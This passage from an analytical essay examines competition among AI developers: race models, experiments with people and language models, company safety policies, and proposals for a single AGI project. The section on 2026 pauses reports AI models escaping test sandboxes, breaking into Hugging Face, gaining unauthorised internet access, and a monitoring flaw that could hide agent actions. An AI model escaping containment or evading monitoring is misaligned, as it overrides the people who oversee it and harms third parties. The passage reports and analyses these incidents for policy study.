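| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These results depend on inputs that are assumptions rather than estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The 8.3% therefore follows from the assumed speed of the race, and nobody measured how much a real lab would give up to finish a month earlier.

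A lab that spends 0.06% of its computing power on research has almost stopped. It still finishes because Gan assumes that available computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, which multiplies it almost 3,000-fold over the 69 months. A rule that limits the delay to 12 months is easier to imagine in practice, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

The gap remains even if the assumed danger is cut by half or more. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule lowers the chance to 3.8%, and a racing lab's threshold is 1.7%, compared with 0.25% under the rule. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, the prize isn't needed to explain a race as fast as the one Gan assumes. Discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push the labs past that speed, because a month's delay then adds little safety.

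The case for slowing down also depends on safety knowledge growing during the delay. If it did not grow, V would be negative throughout the calibrated model, because delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems. Labs would then have no reason to slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule. Anyone who thinks safety research makes real progress only by studying the most capable systems will put V lower than Gan does.

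One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule for all labs. If one of the three labs adopted the 0.06% share alone, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%. This fall is 27% as large as the one from a common rule. Requiring more safety work also reduces the risk less if labs' speed isn't limited. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing labs increased their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk was still 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk was 4%.

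Even the common rule is based on the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A rule that suited the labs perfectly could therefore still be too permissive for the public. The joint payoff also leaves out the public's benefits from faster progress, such as earlier medical treatments, which would favour a more permissive rule.

### More labs, and research that everyone can read

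With the same values of κ, B and Π, Gan's threshold is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Each extra lab adds a rival to take the prize from and shrinks the share of the total hazard that each lab counts as its own.

However, part of this increase comes from the way Gan measures danger. The main version assumes that, at any given research share, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous however many labs it contains. Adding a fourth lab therefore makes each of the other three less dangerous, which is odd if every lab runs its own systems and can lose control of them independently. Gan's alternative keeps the hazard of each lab fixed at its level in the three-lab case. The condition becomes

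V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

This gives thresholds of about 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake and each lab may slow down. Total risk still rises with each added lab in the calibrated cases of one to five labs, because there are more places where something can go wrong. Gan found this numerically and did not prove that it always holds.

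*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources, where whatever a firm spends on speed it cannot spend on safety. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. In the model, when more firms divide the pool, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Adding a lab that brings its own computing power is a different case, because it adds resources instead of dividing existing ones.

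They also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than this, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, much as people may rush for the exit of a crowded theatre even though the rush makes everyone less safe. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Consolidation, limits on resources, binding commitments or the entry of a cautious public developer can therefore improve welfare in some environments.

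In Gan's model, the race would also end, with every lab still in existence, if each lab published all its capability findings immediately. The labs would all work from one shared frontier, so none could get ahead and the prize would give them no reason to hurry. A lab that did extra research would speed up every lab's systems, including its own, and would therefore face all of the added risk. The condition for accepting a month's delay falls to V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule.

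Gan's result applies to complete and immediate publication of research findings, which is much more than releasing a finished model's weights. Real releases fall short of this. A lab that publishes after six months keeps a six-month lead, which in Gan's calibration still multiplies its odds against each rival by about 1.6. Labs also keep some research private, which restores the motive to race. A finding published in one country reaches rivals in another, who may publish nothing in return. The model also does not cover who would pay for research whose results every competitor receives the same day.

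### Rivals who can watch and respond

Labs in Gan's model choose a research share and keep to it. If they could observe one another and change speed, they might hold back without any rule, because each would know that speeding up would lead the others to speed up too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when this would happen between two firms.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and public preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β.

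The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing together along the safety threshold. The outcome depends on λ, the constant disaster rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the model's changing danger.

| Danger from racing | Which behaviour can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
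| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. If the danger is smaller than that, both firms prefer the race. The upper limit is the profit growth a firm gives up by pacing alone while its rival races. If the danger is above that limit, each firm does better by pacing, whatever its rival does. Between the limits, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither wants to pace alone.

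In one example, g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. A firm with a small lead considers pacing until its rival catches up. If the rival would then pace too, both would stay safe for good. If the rival would race regardless, pacing gives the leader a payoff about 1.5% lower than racing at once. That small loss is enough to make the leader race, even though both firms would prefer the safe outcome.

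Which of these outcomes occurs depends partly on transparency. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can develop a system in secret for a fixed time before deploying it, which could let a firm build a lead before its rival noticed and responded. If λ stays between the two limits, pacing can last only if this delay is short enough. If racing is dangerous enough to put λ above the upper limit, pacing can last however long the delay is. If λ is below the lower limit, pacing cannot last even with full transparency.

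This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model can do less with it. Each team learns how strong its rivals are and then makes a single choice, so it can use the knowledge only to judge how much risk it needs to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so they can respond if a rival stops cooperating. Their account seems closer to the situation of companies that release new models every few months, provided that the releases reveal what the companies have built internally.

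The models also differ on the effects of better safety research. In Gan's calibration, making safety research 25% more productive leads racing labs to raise their capability research from 50% to 61%, which offsets part of the gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a faster-rising safety threshold makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms can advance quickly without danger and have less to gain from racing ahead of the threshold.

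The companion paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why good monitoring may not be enough. In its model, two firms advance at a fixed speed until they stop, and they cannot restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If detection is too slow, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop, and if that suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

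The companion paper also finds that, with perfect monitoring, competing firms advance at least as far as a monopolist would. A monopolist accepts some risk and keeps advancing until the profit from going further no longer outweighs the danger to itself, ignoring the danger to everyone else.

### Races between people and between language models

Models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants online and told each to run a company competing to develop a technology. In every round, each participant chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth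 round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied companies shared them. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each company ends with 59 points if both always choose Safe. A company that chooses Unsafe once against a rival that always chooses Safe wins the whole prize at a 10% risk, which raises its expected score to about 99 points. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7.

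The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about equally often with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, this multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8 to 1.9.

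The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often when both had previously played safe, but the statistical evidence for this was marginal in one version of the analysis and insufficient in another. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more carefully people would have behaved alone. An unsafe company risked only its own earnings, so the experiment helps show how a prize tempts people to take risks but doesn't directly test whether they ignore harm to others.

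AI systems may come to make some of these decisions themselves, or advise the people who make them. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The rates at which the players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds varied widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
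| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People also behaved in more varied ways than most of the models. The researchers grouped the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. A model with a rate close to the human average, such as GPT-5.4-nano, did not necessarily respond to its opponent as people did.

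It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. When they gave it the arithmetic for each possible move, it chose Unsafe 61% of the time, up from 52%.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five models, which bear more directly on how many developers there should be. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), but the order reversed when the prompt described its executive as very willing to take risks. Since a sentence in the prompt can reverse the result, these races are better evidence about particular models and prompts than about how adding a competitor affects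 a market.

### Losing influence without a disaster

In all of these models and experiments, the danger is a single catastrophic event. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition could also take away people's influence gradually, without any AI seizing power or anyone intending the result. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, they need people less.

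A firm that replaces its staff with AI may only want lower costs, but its competitors then have to do the same or lose business. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less need to keep ordinary citizens prosperous, much as some oil-rich states can fund themselves without taxing their people. These effects can reinforce one another, since money buys political influence, and politics and culture shape which uses of AI people accept. This could happen even if each AI system did what its owner wanted, because the harm is an externality of many separate decisions, each of which removes only a little of people's collective bargaining power.

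One reply is that aligned AI would also make people better at defending their interests. Someone with a capable and loyal AI adviser could see the process coming, vote against it and invest in the companies that gained from it. People could keep their influence without working, as long as they kept their votes and owned enough of the economy.

This reply is convincing where ownership is widespread and political rights are secure, but less so for people who own little and depend on their wages. It also doesn't remove the competitive pressure. A good adviser might tell a company that all firms would benefit from keeping more people in charge, but that the company would lose customers if it did so alone.

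## What have competing AI companies done about safety in 2025 and 2026?

Between April 2025 and December 2026, AI companies added some safety measures that made them look better than their rivals, which fits the view that customers' freedom to leave keeps developers careful. They also dropped some measures that slowed them down, or accepted them only when everyone else did, which fits the race models.

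### Promises that depend on rivals

Large developers publish policies that commit them to particular safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

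The framework also has a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions: the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to the clause.

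The third condition is weaker than it looks, because it is easiest to meet when a rival has already been careless. Someone who can get help with a cyberattack from the rival's model gains little from a second model that offers the same help, so OpenAI could relax its safeguards without adding much to the overall risk. If every developer reasoned this way, one careless release could lower standards across the industry.

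Anthropic used to make stronger safety commitments. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to comply with its safety procedures.

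Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, and blamed a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

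The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even malicious insiders could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to log all critical development work, search the logs for threats and attempt ambitious security research, but it says it cannot guarantee on its own that such advanced AI will be safe. An appendix contains further commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.4, from July 2026.

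One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the earlier policy had clearly been unconditional, which made the change massive. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic had also dropped a smaller commitment before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it reached the third, but according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without the full definition. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define thresholds for the fourth level.

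Gan's model of racing labs supports only part of Anthropic's reasoning. When one lab in the model slows down alone, the risk still falls, though much less than under a common rule. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe. That could be true if the developer that pauses is more careful than the others, but in Gan's model all labs devote the same share of their computing power to safety.

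The least careful frontier developer has a lot of influence over the others under both policies, because OpenAI's clause allows it to do less if one rival is careless, and Anthropic's appendix requires it to do more only if its relevant rivals are careful. These policies are good evidence for the critics of decentralisation, particularly because Anthropic gave rivalry as the reason for its change. However, a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise also has a reason to blame its competitors.

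### What rivals copy from one another

The same policies show that companies copy one another's safety practices. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with their own. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for which risks to track.

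Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks recruitment drives much of this copying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who were attracted by one of Anthropic's practices to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

If he is right, employees provide an organic incentive that customers cannot. The family in the earlier example never sees the joints behind the plaster, but the electrician's apprentice does. An engineer can likewise see a laboratory skimping on its tests, and can take a job at a more careful one if another laboratory exists.

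The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whatever attracted them to the job, so rivals may get a false impression of what recruits care about. He also doubts that the bargain is good if even the best practices are inadequate. Amodei concedes that Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

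Employees also put public pressure on their companies. Staff at frontier laboratories published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei links to in his September essay, discussed below. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) recounts that the essay appeared as a researcher, Jacob Coxon, was leaving Anthropic with a warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. The timing suggests that staff helped to change the company's position, though Amodei gives other reasons.

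Rivals can also look for each other's faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Having more than one developer helps here, because each has its own tests and a commercial interest in finding what the other missed. But each also knew that the other would be publishing about it, which gave it a reason to soften its criticism. Tests of released models also provide little information about what a company is doing with its unreleased systems.

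### Pauses after the incidents of 2026

The loss of customers played little visible part in the training pauses of 2026. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in harmed another organisation, so the threat of losing dissatisfied users might have done little to prevent it. OpenAI nevertheless suspended training of its most powerful models for two weeks in August.

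It stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The table also includes two delays at Anthropic, which happened without such an incident.

| Pause or delay | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, August | Over, although the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September | Over after 11 days, on 1 October |
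| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to the initial training of its next model | Training due to start in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's pause in the general release of new frontier models | Continuing until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI used the September pause to strengthen its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that the agents escaped to the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, and that the company closed these routes before it resumed training. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI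 training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which counts against the bleakest reading of the race models. Amodei says that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the eleven-day pause probably lost OpenAI only a small part of a typical lead. The new monitoring may be a bigger disadvantage. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power for research.

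OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, while its competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of Anthropic's delay.

Amodei wrote that test incidents similar to OpenAI's, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Test incidents at Meta and Google involved the same contractor, Irregular. If a shared contractor's work is at fault in a case like this, a customer who switches from one company to the other does not avoid the problem, and neither company gains a reputation for being more careful.

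### A call to slow down together

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

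His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

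Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and said OpenAI would also adopt the idea of evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Meta disagreed with the call, but later that month it signed a voluntary accord at the White House with five other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the accord did not require any of them to slow down.

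These responses roughly match the predictions of Gan's model, in which labs refuse to slow down alone but would all welcome a common rule. Infobae makes a related criticism of Amodei's plan, that Anthropic committed on its own only to letting others watch it, while slowing down depended on other companies and governments. An endorsement on social media is also easy to give, so it is weak evidence that Altman or Musk would have accepted a binding limit.

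For the second step, companies would also need the government to exempt them from American antitrust law so that they could discuss limits on progress, Infobae reports. Those laws exist partly because competitors who discuss how fast to improve their products might agree to serve customers badly. An exemption could therefore reduce the pressure to race but weaken the competition that organic incentives depend on, unless it covered only the pace of dangerous capabilities. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

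### What happened to the promise of evaluators

Anthropic kept much of its promise within five weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

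By late November METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, had published an estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the increase due to help from AI (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Rivals that want to pace one another need this kind of information, and they have more reason to believe it when it comes from an outsider with access to internal data.

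On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for a first phase with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four have relevant expertise, but their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, mainly investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer study intended for early 2027. METR had proposed a broad survey, but will look for misaligned behaviour in one very large training run.

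Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's pilot programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and may speak only to certain staff. None of their assignments includes checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main job Amodei had proposed for evaluators. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. The company could still expand the pilot.

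In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding assessors. Whoever is right, the episode could make employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators, whose work depends on them. It could also weaken pressure from staff, who are among the few people who can see faults that customers miss.

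Both companies still control who examines them. Reuters had earlier reported that both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible, but its other evaluators have less freedom than METR. One of them, Faculty, is owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

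Even an independent evaluator with full access would have to use immature methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings.

Rivalry pushed OpenAI to match Anthropic's announcement almost at once, so Amodei can fairly count this as part of a race to the top. The pressure to match its substance seems to have been weaker, since most people can see whether a company has promised to admit evaluators but few will read the terms. Critics such as Mowshowitz can still compare the two agreements and point to terms that only one developer has accepted.

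### Slowing down alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, though safety research was exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

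UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

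In Gan's account, racing labs would accept a delay only if it removed a lot of danger. A company that volunteers for a six-week delay may therefore believe that its extra safety work is very valuable, or care more about the danger to others than Gan's labs do. Or the delay may set the company back less than it seems to, since smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei admits will make up some of the lost time.

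TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, adds that Anthropic kept releasing products, with new models on 22 September and 9 November. It also objects that outsiders can't check either the original date for training or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

Some evidence corroborates the delay. Anthropic had already mentioned it in documents it filed in October before selling shares to the public, and false statements in such filings can bring legal penalties. The documents described safety measures as a commercial risk that could slow the company relative to its competitors. Amodei has also said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. If so, the company has accepted larger delays than this one.

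Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. But TechTrenches notes that a major index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors value caution, though it gives no sign that they saw six weeks as a serious loss.

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Rivals can match a general proposal like this much more easily than they can match a delay in training.

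### Other reasons for caution

Besides competition, these companies faced pressure from possible regulation. By October the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into the industry. A company that expects new laws has a reason to show restraint before lawmakers demand it, and may also hope to shape those laws. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a common criticism when he argued that established companies would write any rules aimed at frontier laboratories and shut others out. A mandatory waiting period would also impose on Anthropic's rivals some of the delay that only Anthropic has borne so far.

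Anthropic had a further reason to care about its reputation, since it sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November. But the share sale does not fully explain its conduct on safety. The company warned investors that safety could reduce its revenue, which was unlikely to make the shares more attractive, although the law may have required the warning.

The sample is also very small. Most of the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. If Google or a Chinese developer quietly skipped a safety test to catch up, the public might never hear about it. Decisions to cut corners are therefore probably underreported compared with announcements of caution. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which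 may be an example of cutting corners.

Nobody can know how a single developer would have behaved in the same two years. Without rivals, it might have spent longer on security and avoided the Hugging Face incident. It might also have had less reason to admit evaluators, and its employees would have had no competing laboratory to join. But disclosure of the incident did not depend on a rival, since Hugging Face reported the attack first and OpenAI accepted responsibility several days later. A single project could be exposed in the same way if the organisations it harmed were independent enough to speak up.

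## What happens to incentives when one project is in charge?

Some people who think rivalry makes AI companies careless want to end it by putting all frontier development under one organisation. That organisation would never have to rush a release to beat a domestic competitor. But it would also have no domestic competitor to test its models, hire its unhappy engineers or win over its customers.

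### Who wants a single project

The usual model for a national project is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes one way the government could take control, using the Defense Production Act. The Act lets a president compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defence, and control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the government claimed most of the computing power needed for frontier training, it could in effect stop that training everywhere else without formally nationalising a company. The Act's reach is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

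The commission wanted to win a race with China, so its project would not necessarily be cautious. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for state control because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. Nationalisation need not produce a single project, though, since a government could own several laboratories and let them keep competing.

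*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogy is certainly weak in one respect, because the Manhattan Project began work that hardly anyone in the West was doing, whereas an AI project would absorb existing companies. The Manhattan Project's speed is therefore poor evidence about whether merging AI laboratories would make them faster or slower.

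Other proposals are international. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested in 2017 that AI research could learn from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose member states share the cost of equipment that few could afford alone. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results available. An AI laboratory with the same rules would be easy for outside scientists to inspect, but it could not keep a dangerous discovery secret. It would also add another competitor unless its members agreed to stop frontier training outside it.

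Such a ban is part of the plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought studies how society might handle very advanced AI, and one of its researchers, the philosopher William MacAskill, wrote the plan. He proposes a consortium of democracies, led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

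Supporters of these projects hope for three main benefits. The companies would no longer race one another. Security would improve because the project could draw on government protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep well-resourced states from stealing model weights. Finally, if the project had no foreign rivals, it could stop when it needed to, for example to take the month's delay that each of Gan's racing labs refuses to take alone.

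### Forethought's comparison of one project with several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined these hopes in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They call the paper a rough research note, and by "Western" they mostly mean American.

Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to reduce domestic racing, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also restrain separate companies, and their rivalry might produce a race to the top as well as a race to the bottom. When Hadshar and Davidson compare a single project with several well-regulated companies, they find the difference modest. That comparison assumes regulation that the United States did not yet have in late 2026, when Amodei was still asking Congress to limit the pace of development.

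A single American project could either reduce or increase the pressure to race China. If the United States pooled its computing power and extended its lead from six months to twelve, it could spend six months on safety and still be six months ahead. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, and might do so more efficiently. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project. China could also try to slow it by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories. If politicians had justified the project by the need to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a long lead.

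It is also unclear whether centralising would make model weights more secure. A single project has fewer systems for an attacker to break into and more money to defend them. But it is a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier. Some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, and a very large project could have more of both than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that centralising would do more to keep weights from criminals and terrorists than from China, which has the resources to mount a difficult attack and would have a stronger motive to try.

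Most clearly, power would become more concentrated. The project would hold more resources than any one company does now, and no Western rival could check it. The rest of society would probably have less access to advanced AI, because the project would not need to sell good systems cheaply to keep its customers. The project and the government would also become less independent of each other, because a president could work closely with one project but not with ten AI companies at once.

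Hadshar and Davidson tentatively think that centralising would be net bad because it would concentrate power. They are more confident that nobody should be sure it would be good. They think that how well a single project or a group of companies is run matters more than which of the two a country chooses.

Some supporters of a single project answer that one will emerge anyway, so people should start designing a good one now. Hadshar and Davidson agree that it would be better to design it early than late, but do not think a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. One developer might instead pull far ahead once its AI can automate AI research. To prevent this, a government could require the leader to sell its rivals the weights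 of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

### What a monopoly has to lose

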